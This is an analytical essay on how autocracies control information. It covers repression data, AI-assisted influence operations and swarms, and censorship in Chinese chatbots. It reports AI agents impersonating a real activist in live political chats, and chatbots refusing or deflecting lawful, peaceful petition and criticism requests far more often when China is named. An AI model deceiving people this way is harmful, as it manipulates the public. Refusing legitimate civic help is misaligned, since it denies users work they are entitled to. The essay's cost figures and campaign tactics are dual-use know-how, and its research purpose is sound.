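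Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, described using friction and force together against students who had occupied their schools. In his account, quoted by Guriev and Treisman, he cordoned off the area, cut the water and electricity, warned the parents that dysentery would spread, and waited until the students gave up. He later recommended this approach to China's premier, Li Peng, as an alternative to the killings around Tiananmen Square. Lee's method was much less violent, but it still relied on people who were ready to enforce the cordon and stop students from going out for water and coming back.

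### Arrests that did not silence others

Force can also fail. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) analysed more than 300 million tweets, along with Google searches, from 2010 to 2017 to study what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known people for their online writing. The people who had been imprisoned stopped dissenting online, but their Twitter followers dissented more, and some criticised the ruling family or called for a change of regime. The arrests drew public attention to the prisoners and their causes, and other prominent Saudis carried on as before.

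This is hard to reconcile with the apparent effect of the Weibo campaign. One possible explanation is that Weibo's censors deleted posts while the police arrested people. The Saudi government did not have that control over Twitter, a foreign company, so the prisoners' followers could still find one another. In that case, force and friction would depend equally on each other. The two countries differ in many other ways, though, and two cases cannot settle the question.

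Saudi repression has also changed since the study period. In 2018, security forces abducted Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker accused of running an anonymous account that mocked the government. The New Republic reported in 2021 that a court had sentenced him to 20 years in prison, followed by a 20-year travel ban. Pan and Siegel studied the arrests of famous people, whose followers could think themselves too unimportant to punish, but a sentence like al-Sadhan's makes that harder to believe.

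Such punishment is widespread. In slides presenting the Saudi study, Siegel (2020) reported that 71 percent of the world's internet users lived in countries where people had gone to prison for online activity, and 48 percent in countries where people had suffered torture or death for it. These figures don't show how often such punishment happened.

### Has open force returned?

Guriev and Treisman named Putin's Russia as a leading example of an informational autocracy, which rules mainly by manipulating information. Russia now looks less like one. The European Union counts more than 1,800 political prisoners there, according to The Brussels Times' *EU condemns Russia's repression as political prisoners exceed 1,800* (2026). Only 16 percent of the 2000s leaders had more than 1,000, even by Guriev and Treisman's broader count, which included protesters whom the police held for more than a few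 hours.

Deaths have risen too. The Insider's *Rights group Memorial reports at least 69 victims of political repression* (2026) reports that at least 69 people facing politically motivated persecution have died since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, at least 20 of them from torture or beatings. That is about 15 deaths a year. If all these people died in custody, Russia would have exceeded Guriev and Treisman's threshold of 10 political killings a year during this period, although that threshold applies to the average over a leader's whole time in office.

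Friction has not replaced force in Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. DVB Burmese (2026) reports that the country's prisons hold about 5,000 women for political reasons. That is more than twice the EU's figure for all political prisoners in Russia, though Myanmar has less than half Russia's population. *Political Prisoners Face Torture, Corruption and Harsh Conditions in Burma’s Prisons* (Minn Tent Bo, 2026) describes a report by the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners on how such prisoners are treated.

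The worldwide picture is less clear. CIVICUS Monitor's *Global Findings 2026* places 87 of 198 countries and territories in its two worst categories, "repressed" and "closed", over 20 more than in 2018. But the ratings cover freedom of association, assembly and expression, and can fall because of new laws and permit rules as well as killings. Arete News' *Opposition lawmakers globally bear brunt of human rights abuses* (2026) reports that a watchdog has cases of abuse involving 919 members of parliament in 57 countries, mostly from the opposition. This fits the idea that governments aim force at the few people who could lead others.

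These counts show that a government can go back to open force after years of relying on subtler methods. None of them continues Guriev and Treisman's series, so they cannot be used to tell whether the average dictator has become more violent since 2015.

### Where friction needs force

The claim that friction has replaced force is best supported for what ordinary people in China read, at least until about 2017. The surge in WhatsApp use in Xinjiang when the filters failed in 2023 also supports it. Nothing suggests that the authorities there had become more lenient, so the block had been stopping many people whom fear alone did not deter, even in one of the most heavily policed places in the world.

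When governments want to stop people organising, however, friction probably depends on force. Friction keeps most people from hearing about a protest, and the threat of prison deters the few who could spread the word. Governments reserve their harshest punishments for journalists, activists and opposition politicians, and many people in China seem to avoid protest out of fear.

Some well-known cases fit the idea that regimes switch to force when friction fails, but the evidence is mostly based on timing. Guriev and Treisman suggest that Turkey may have reverted to overt dictatorship after the coup attempt of 2016, when the government detained tens of thousands of people. Russia's repression grew after the invasion of Ukraine. A coup attempt or a war could push a government towards force even if its quieter methods were still working. By contrast, the reported upgrade of China's firewall after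 the Instagram block of 2014 added friction rather than force.

Some governments facing an uprising have shut down the internet altogether. This is an extreme form of friction, and it loses friction's main advantage because people can't mistake a national blackout for a slow connection. Roberts's dissertation cites research which found that Egypt's 2011 blackout undermined the government's legitimacy because everyone could see it.

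China's current campaign against VPNs could be a better test than any of these cases, because the government is adding punishment to an existing barrier. If VPN use falls sharply while prices and connection speeds stay about the same, fear of punishment will have deterred people who were willing to put up with the friction.

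## What AI changes about flooding

Flooding a conversation takes many more people than slowing down a website. In Zhanggong, officials from more than 200 government offices wrote posts for a single district. If AI could do most of that work, a ruler would need fewer willing officials, and fewer people could leak emails about it.

A flooding campaign has five stages. Its operators choose a subject, write the material, run the accounts that post it, get it in front of readers, and adjust to the response. AI lets operators write the material at very little expense, but it has done much less to help them attract readers.

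### What AI does at each stage

To choose a subject, operators need to know what people are talking about and what divides them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a technology company in Istanbul that used Anthropic's model Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections. The platform combined census and electoral data to target Malaysian voters on race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that users whose vocabulary suggested ties to China's police asked ChatGPT to assess how the public might react to protests, school bullying and crowds in Shanghai. A government would want such assessments before it started a burst of distracting posts, although these users may have wanted them for other purposes.

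AI saves the most labour in writing. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that repeatedly asked Claude for the same batch of 15 headlines, three false news stories and 15 descriptions of accompanying images. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories for livestreams aimed at rural voters. The saving is smaller in some languages. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that models perform worse in many African languages than in English. This makes automated campaigns in those languages clumsier, but it also weakens the software meant to detect them.

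AI can also write the code that logs in to accounts and schedules their posts. The platform aimed at Malaysia managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, each of which behaved like an ordinary user for a while before joining a campaign.

Reaching readers depends mostly on things that AI cannot generate, such as followers, airtime and the cooperation of a platform. But AI may be opening one new route to readers, through chatbots that repeat false claims. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a candidate for the US Senate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who gets a false claim from a chatbot may never see the obscure account that posted it.

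Adjusting to the response means finding out which posts worked and writing more like them. The company in Istanbul used Claude to build dashboards that counted likes and views, but people still decided what to do with the numbers. The evidence that AI can make these adjustments by itself comes mainly from simulations.

### The price of 448 million posts

King and colleagues scaled up from Zhanggong's leaked emails to estimate that there are 448 million government posts a year. At one minute each, the posts would take about 7.5 million hours to write, or a year's work for some 3,700 people working 2,000 hours each. If each person cost US$10,000 a year, the writing would cost about US$37 million, which gives an idea of how much AI could save.

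AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and usually set prices per million tokens. At 100 tokens each, the same posts come to 44.8 billion tokens. Prices vary widely between models, so the table uses two round figures for illustration.

| Who writes the posts | Cost per post | Cost of 448 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Officials at US$10,000 a year | 8.3 cents | US$37 million |
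| AI at US$10 per million tokens | 0.1 cents | US$448,000 |
| AI at US$1 per million tokens | 0.01 cents | US$44,800 |

At these prices, AI is about 80 to 800 times cheaper than the officials. Processing the model's instructions also costs money. If every post needed 1,000 tokens of instructions, at the same price per token, the cost would rise elevenfold. Operators can avoid most of this increase by asking for many posts at once. Anthropic found a marketer in Kenya who requested political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Sharing the same instructions across a batch of that size would add only 20 percent to the cost.

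Checking the posts could cost more than writing them. If officials spent five seconds approving each one, the work would take about 310 people working full time. To get the full saving, a government would have to let the model publish without supervision and accept that it might occasionally post something embarrassing or mention the subject it was meant to distract from.

The comparison also overstates how much money the Chinese government would save, because the Zhanggong officials probably wrote their posts as part of their ordinary jobs. AI would free some of their time or let them write far more posts in the same time.

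### Why writing may not be the bottleneck

A batch of tweets from early 2026 suggests that a tweet's text has little effect on how many people see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but since one prompt produced them all, the most likely explanation for the difference is the size of the accounts.

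The same user asked ChatGPT for help with plans to interfere in Africa, including by recruiting local agents and organising large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to US$600,000 a year, which is more than it would cost to generate all 448 million posts at US$10 per million tokens.

Accounts also cost money, especially if platforms keep removing them. Suppose a new account costs US$1 and lasts for 100 posts. Accounts then cost one cent per post, ten times as much as the writing at the higher AI price. If the platform caught each account after ten posts, accounts would cost ten cents per post, more than the officials' wages in the table. Detection can therefore make flooding expensive again even if the text is free.

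Platforms do remove many accounts. X took down 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026), but the number removed does not show how many remain. Some operators seem to be responding by using AI to make accounts more convincing rather than more numerous. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the company Two Six Technologies of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that the accounts were behaving more like people and using AI for images and translation, rather than flooding the site with easily generated material.

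A government that floods its own country has fewer of these problems, because it can order domestic platforms to leave its accounts alone and show their posts to more people. Making posts easier to write therefore helps a government more at home than abroad, so evidence from foreign campaigns may not apply to campaigns aimed at a ruler's own citizens.

### What AI companies have caught

Most documented cases come from reports by the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases, including covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran, and comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rated operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 for material that stays within one community on one platform to 6 for the greatest public impact.

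| Operation | Operator | Known output | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | One marketer | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| Criticism of US data centres and tariffs | Two groups, probably in China | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
| Fake local news for six continents | French advertising agency | 8,913 articles, about 70 sites, over 320 X accounts | 2 |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 X accounts, one fake news site | 2 |
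| False news in Bangladesh | One person | 1,500 headlines, 300 stories | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 social media accounts | 3 |
| Comments and posts for Rybar | Rybar network | Posts in Russian, English and Spanish | 3 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Russian state-aligned group | Daily programmes | 4 |

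In this table, how much an operation published bears little relation to how many people it reached. The French agency published thousands of articles in about 20 languages, but most of the ones Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The operation with the highest rating had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner reportedly founded in 2017, years before ChatGPT. Four other people used Claude to write for Russian state media, including the news agency RIA Novosti and the broadcaster RT. AI let one employee there do the work of several, and the outlets already had an audience.

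The low ratings may make AI-assisted campaigns look weaker than they are. AI companies often catch operators who are still preparing material, before anyone could have read it. The companies also cannot see people who run a model on their own computers, which the most capable operators have good reason to do. On the other hand, a company that publicizes the campaigns it catches has an interest in showing that the threat is serious.

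In the most detailed case in OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user whom the company links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These progress reports described 300 operators in a single province and thousands of fake accounts. One of more than 100 tactics was to flood conversations critical of the Communist Party with praise for it or with irrelevant material. Teams had also experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which they could run themselves.

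ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without its help. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days, and OpenAI found no video from the campaign with more than four views. According to another of the user's reports, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. We can infer little from these figures about the millions of posts that the user described on Chinese networks, where the authorities control the platforms.

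Some of the tactics could work even if nobody read or believed the posts, because they make one person harder to find, which is a form of friction. The operators claimed to have created dozens of imitations of the X account of Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, so that people searching for Hui would find the fakes. OpenAI found several such accounts near the top of X's search results. The operators also claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints about Hui's replies. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm why.

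Commercial suppliers appear to offer similar services in China. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. The documents suggest that GoLaxy has turned to generative AI for influence campaigns in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They are good evidence of what the company was trying to do, but a supplier's internal papers may well exaggerate how effective its product is.

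Interest in these tools extends beyond authoritarian governments. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reports that the US military wanted machine-learning technology for overseas propaganda campaigns, in part to "suppress dissenting arguments". *Channeling Augustus*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes using AI agents (models that can operate software and carry out a series of tasks by themselves) to gather and sort material, suggest when and where to post, and write messages for particular audiences. Both documents concern plans, and neither is evidence that the United States has run such a campaign.

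### Two hundred thousand accounts on X

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts. About 200 of them had posted material meant to influence American debate over AI and energy. X did not explain what the other accounts were doing, according to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026).

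Operators built networks about this large before AI could write convincing posts cheaply, so size alone is not a sign of AI. In 2019, Twitter, now X, suspended one that targeted the protests in Hong Kong. In 2020, it disclosed a network of 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 more that amplified them.

Zhang also describes a cruder kind of flooding that doesn't require good writing. During the protests against China's COVID-19 lockdowns in November 2022, people who searched Twitter for the names of major Chinese cities found pornography, escort advertisements and gambling posts. In January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, accused the Chinese government of filling search results with pornography whenever there was unrest. He estimated that the government had 5 million to 10 million accounts created before X restricted new registrations.

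If that attribution is right, the stock of old accounts is more valuable than any language model. The spam works by making readers scroll further, ten times as far if it fills 90 percent of the results, so it does not need to interest anyone. AI could make it more effective by producing false eyewitness reports, which readers and filters would find harder to recognise and skip than pornography.

### AI swarms

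An AI swarm is a large group of coordinated AI-run accounts that persist over time and adapt to how people respond. The automated accounts in an ordinary botnet repeat slogans or repost messages on a schedule, whereas a swarm could hold conversations, draw on earlier ones, detect which arguments were failing and divide tasks among its accounts.

Schroeder and colleagues divide AI-assisted campaigns into four levels. At the lowest level, people use AI to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, many accounts have distinct invented identities, but people still direct them. At the third, agents change their messages or targets in response to readers, with less supervision. At the fourth, which they consider speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Having many AI-written posts or fake accounts is not enough to make a campaign a swarm.

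In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect to see teams of people and AI first, with AI producing and translating content in bulk and people contributing judgement, local knowledge and a trusted name. For example, an influencer might choose one of twenty AI-written messages and post it as a personal opinion.

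Other reporting from the same autumn suggests that the gap is closing. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) describes hundreds of agents that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. Security researchers and anonymous US officials attributed the campaigns to Iran, China and groups in Israel. The officials said the agents had handled every stage with minimal human involvement, but that the campaigns were crude.

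Both claims can be true. Opening accounts and posting without supervision requires autonomy, but a swarm must also keep its identities over time and change tactics when readers respond, which a crude burst of posts doesn't require. Still, after these reports, "no clear evidence" is a statement about scale and sophistication, and doesn't mean that nobody has tried.

Anthropic describes an operation with some of the missing features. It links the operators to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators shared an AI agent that had long-term memory files and could keep producing material without a person directing each session, though a committee still approved the material. The agent analyzed about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking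 to an AI-assisted account.

Researchers use simulations to study what fuller automation might do. In a University of Southern California simulation cited by the World Economic Forum, 500 AI agents coordinated by themselves to promote a political candidate on an artificial social network. This shows that agents can coordinate, but not that they could evade a real platform's defences or interest real voters. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates whole campaigns because platforms restrict access to their data and important signs of a campaign may become clear only once it is over. For the same reasons, a real swarm could operate for some time before outsiders had clear evidence of it.

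### Producing posts and changing minds

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Most of the evidence above concerns production. It shows that a few people can now publish as much as a newsroom, but not whether their output changes what anyone thinks.

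A 2025 study by Wack and colleagues examined a state-backed site that adopted generative AI. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, the site published more articles after the change, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. AI may not have caused the increase, since the operators may also have hired staff or received more money at the time. The survey result suggests that an operator can publish more articles without making them less believable, though readers who find the articles credible may still not be persuaded by them.

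The best evidence that AI can change political views comes from conversations with chatbots. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss experiments in which talking to a chatbot shifted voters' preferences between candidates. In other experiments, chatbots that answered people's arguments with evidence reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. Unlike a mass-produced post, a chatbot can respond to the particular reason a person gives for a belief.

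These experiments show what happens once somebody is paying attention to a chatbot, but they do not test how an operator would get that attention. Study participants will read several replies about politics, whereas people on social media can leave after one. The Iranian exiles got around this by impersonating someone their targets already knew. This is much harder to do to millions of people, because most would soon notice if their friends started behaving oddly.

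AI-written posts could also mislead politicians about what the public thinks, as Warren and colleagues suggested of Storm-1516. Schroeder and colleagues point out that only 36 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025. Those users include many journalists, officials and politicians, who may mistake a manufactured online consensus for national opinion.

### A distraction for each reader

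Persuasion is meant to change what people think about a subject, whereas distraction gives them something else to think about. After a factory explosion, a government that wanted to persuade people might claim that the factory had been safe. To distract them, it could show transfer rumours to football fans and news about school admissions to parents. All of that could be true and unrelated to politics, so fact-checking it would not help.

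The cheerful posts from Zhanggong were the same for everyone, and most people probably found them dull. In the earlier model of a reader's choice, 37 percent of people sought a blocked item during a crisis when it took 15 minutes to reach. Suppose the government promotes football, which is worth 15 minutes to half the population and nothing to the rest. The share falls to 25 percent, which is still just enough for a protest in the model. If AI could find every person something worth 15 minutes to them, the share would fall to 14 percent without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

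Using AI to personalise distraction is a projection. The documented operators who tailored their material to particular groups or individuals were mostly trying to win support, discredit opponents or recruit. The chatbot experiments measured opinions, so they don't show how well personalised distraction would work. A suitable experiment would give people a choice between important news and other material, personalise the other material for a randomly chosen half of them, and record what everyone read.

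AI-made distractions might not have a large effect, because commercial apps already choose videos and posts to suit each user, from a supply that nobody could exhaust. A new distraction makes a difference only if it is more attractive than the best thing already in the feed. A government might gain more by getting a popular app to change what it recommends during a crisis than by generating anything new.

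Others expect personalisation to matter a great deal. *Slopagande* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) presents the work of Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, who use "slopaganda" to mean unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that earlier technology could amplify a message on a massive scale but could not tailor it to each person. In their account, alarming material captures people's attention and leaves false beliefs that partly survive correction. Operators then measure people's reactions and use the results to target them again. Each step draws on cognitive science research, but that does not show that the whole cycle works on real audiences.

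Much of this material may not come from propagandists. Fines Schlumberger reports that an investigation by Reset Tech, a non-governmental organisation, found that the great majority of slopaganda operators had no political aim and were trying to make money from clicks. Their posts could add to the clutter that readers must search through, at no cost to a government. But these operators choose divisive political subjects because those attract the most traffic, and a ruler who wanted people to stop thinking about politics would probably prefer posts on other subjects, such as football.

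## AI that refuses, filters and ranks information

A flood of posts affects people who have to scroll through it, but someone who asks an AI assistant can skip the posts and get a single answer. The assistant's developer controls what that answer contains, so a government with power over the developer gains a new way to add friction.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city, and it produced a detailed plan. When they changed the city names to Chinese ones, Kimi gave no plan and directed them to official channels.

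### An answer that only one person sees

An assistant can refuse a request or deflect it by changing the subject. It can also answer but leave out an important fact, or give much less detail than it would on another topic. All of these raise the cost *k* in the earlier model of a reader's choice, because the user has to look elsewhere. Omission may work better than refusal, because a fluent answer with a gap in it gives people no reason to keep looking.

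Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. Outside researchers have no archive of private chats comparable to Weiboscope's collection of Weibo posts, so they have to question the chatbots themselves and guess what real users ask. Readers may also notice that a deleted post is missing. A user can share a screenshot of a refusal, but it does not prove that anyone else would get the same response.

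An AI assistant's refusals can affect what people do as well as what they read. A platform's moderators decide which posts may circulate, but an assistant can also refuse to draft a leaflet, translate an appeal or plan a meeting. People did these things before AI existed, so a refusal leaves them no worse off than they were then. Refusals would do more harm if people came to depend on assistants for such work.

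### What Chinese chatbots leave out

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) measured how often models withhold political information. They asked four models developed in China and five developed elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the full set up to 100 times per model. Many of the questions were about subjects the Chinese government had censored before, such as protests and dissidents.

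When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

Some answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, to a question about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were in the same range as the foreign models. Some of the errors may also be ordinary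 mistakes by models that had little information about the subject.

Pan and Xu expect these gaps to matter most to people who know little about politics. Well-informed users may ask a sensitive question mainly to test the chatbot, while others need the answer. Refusals, like the firewall, would then burden less-informed people most. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so a person who wants a second opinion from it needs a VPN. The study did not follow users, so it does not show how many give up after a refusal.

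### Changing only the place

A model that refuses many political questions may simply be cautious about politics everywhere. To find out what sets off refusals, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests on 18 topics, such as pensions and online speech. They varied three things:

- The request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.
- The user wanted either to organise other people, for example in a petition or strike, or to research and write something alone.
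- The user either supported or opposed the government's policy.

Everything the users proposed was lawful and peaceful. Versions about different places differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The researchers gave the requests to ten models, including two small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The table shows how often each group of models refused in English.

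| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Changing a request's setting from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. The results for fictional places show that an unfamiliar city name alone did not cause this increase.

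The purpose of the request mattered too. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three kinds of place:

| What the user wanted to do | Supporting the government | Opposing the government |
|---|---|---|
| Research or write alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

On average, requests for help organising others raised refusals by 27 points, while opposition to the government raised them by 15. The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it. Earlier research found that China's human censors were similarly concerned with the potential for collective action. Part of the effect may be general caution about organising, because refusals also rose by 8 points for non-political organising, such as a charity book drive.

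The chatbots were less selective than those censors. They refused 42 percent of requests to criticise a policy without mobilising anyone. Three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled such requests as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time, so they could evidently tell the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because they fear the consequences of blocking too little. Such refusals would keep some complaints about local officials from a ruler who wants to hear them, although the company could still see the complaints in users' requests.

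When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points, but the effect of naming China fell to about 20 points. The models also sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23 percent of their answers to political requests, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting these deflections as refusals widens the gap between China and other places, but it remains smaller than in English. Someone who tested the models only in English, or counted only outright refusals, would miss much of this friction.

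Two AI models classified most of the responses, and the judgements they agreed on closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480. The coding of the Chinese responses was still preliminary. Liu and colleagues also found that a model that refuses more often is not necessarily harder to get around.

### Why the developer's country does not reveal the cause

Chinese law is an obvious explanation for these refusals. Since August 2023, rules on generative AI have required companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before they launch a service that could influence public opinion. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

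But Chinese and American developers also differ in their training text, computing power, customers and engineering choices, any of which could explain a difference between their models. Isolating the effect of the legal system would require the same company to build the same model under two legal systems.

Pan and Xu tried to narrow down the possible explanations. If Chinese training text alone explained the refusals, Chinese and foreign models should both refuse mainly when people write in Chinese. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. This gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that a general lack of ability is not the main reason for it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect. That timing fits the legal explanation, but ChatGLM is only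 one model, and its academic origins could also explain its openness.

Liu and colleagues show that a comparison by country can depend on which models are included. In a separate test, they compared refusals of harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and US models was 18 points larger for the political requests. They then tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese", and about a quarter of these labellings produced a difference at least as large. When they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

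The experiment with place names avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself. It shows that mentioning China changes the response, but not why. US models also refused 23 percent of requests about China but almost none about other places, and Chinese law is unlikely to be the direct reason. These models may have treated organising in China as dangerous for the user, or learned the pattern from their training text. If the same causes added 23 points to the Chinese models' refusals, another 39 points would still need an explanation.

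### Filters around the model

The software around Chinese chatbots offers more direct evidence of deliberate censorship. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 80 potentially sensitive questions in March 2025. They asked each question five times in English, five times in simplified Chinese and five times in traditional Chinese, and recorded both what appeared on the screen and the data that the services sent to their computer.

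All five services had filters separate from the model. Some filters stopped a question before the model could answer it. Others acted after a web search, or removed an answer the model had started to write. When the researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, it sent a correct answer to their computer, but the screen showed a message about a connection problem and inappropriate content. Baidu's chatbot sometimes suggested talking about a different topic.

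Baidu's filters blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once. The number was 117 for Kimi, 88 for DeepSeek, 62 for Qwen and 14 for ByteDance's Doubao. These figures exclude refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao was not necessarily the most open.

A model's training text cannot explain why separate software deletes its finished answer. Someone at the company must have added the filter, most likely because the law requires the company to block such content. The deletions are good evidence that political filtering was in use by early 2025, but they do not show how much of the refusal in the other studies was due to the law.

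The filters that checked questions were very consistent, but those that checked answers were erratic. Of the 349 questions they blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 on all five attempts. A user who tried again might therefore get the answer, or might conclude that the service was unreliable, in which case the filtering would be easy to deny, as it is when a website is slow.

### State media in the training data

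A government can also influence chatbots without having any power over their developers. When it makes newspapers print its scripts, those scripts end up on the internet, where AI companies collect text to train their models.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process in six studies. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is about 41 times as many as came from the Chinese-language Wikipedia.

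The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, where between 3 and 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of all the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this material.

Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested commercial models for traces of the state's articles. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of those articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that the training data included those phrases.

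Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called the country a democracy.

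The researchers also put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. When the question was about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for other questions. The researchers repeated this comparison with the newest models available when the article came out in May 2026, and the results are on the project's website.

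The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from the others in many other ways. The experiment with Llama 2 is stronger evidence of causation, but it can't show how large the effect is in commercial models, which companies train differently.

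This influence is a form of flooding that reaches people through chatbots instead of news feeds. Readers of a Party newspaper know who publishes it, but people who get the same phrasing from an American chatbot may take it for a neutral summary. The studies measured how favourable the answers were, so they do not show whether the models left out important facts.

### Alignment methods as a censor's tool

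AI companies use alignment methods to make models behave as intended, for example by refusing to explain how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who improve these methods are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. They describe three points at which a developer can intervene:

- Before training, developers can filter the text that a model learns from. This removes information most thoroughly, but it is expensive because they have to train the model from scratch.
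- After the initial training, they can teach the model which answers to prefer and which requests to refuse. This costs less and lasts, although others can sometimes undo it.
- While the model is in use, they can give it hidden instructions or run a separate filter. This is cheap and quick but leaves the model's knowledge intact.

Ball and Hackemann cite political uses of training-data filtering, refusals and output filtering in China. Chinese companies reportedly use keyword lists to remove problematic material from training data. China's regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi with a refusal.

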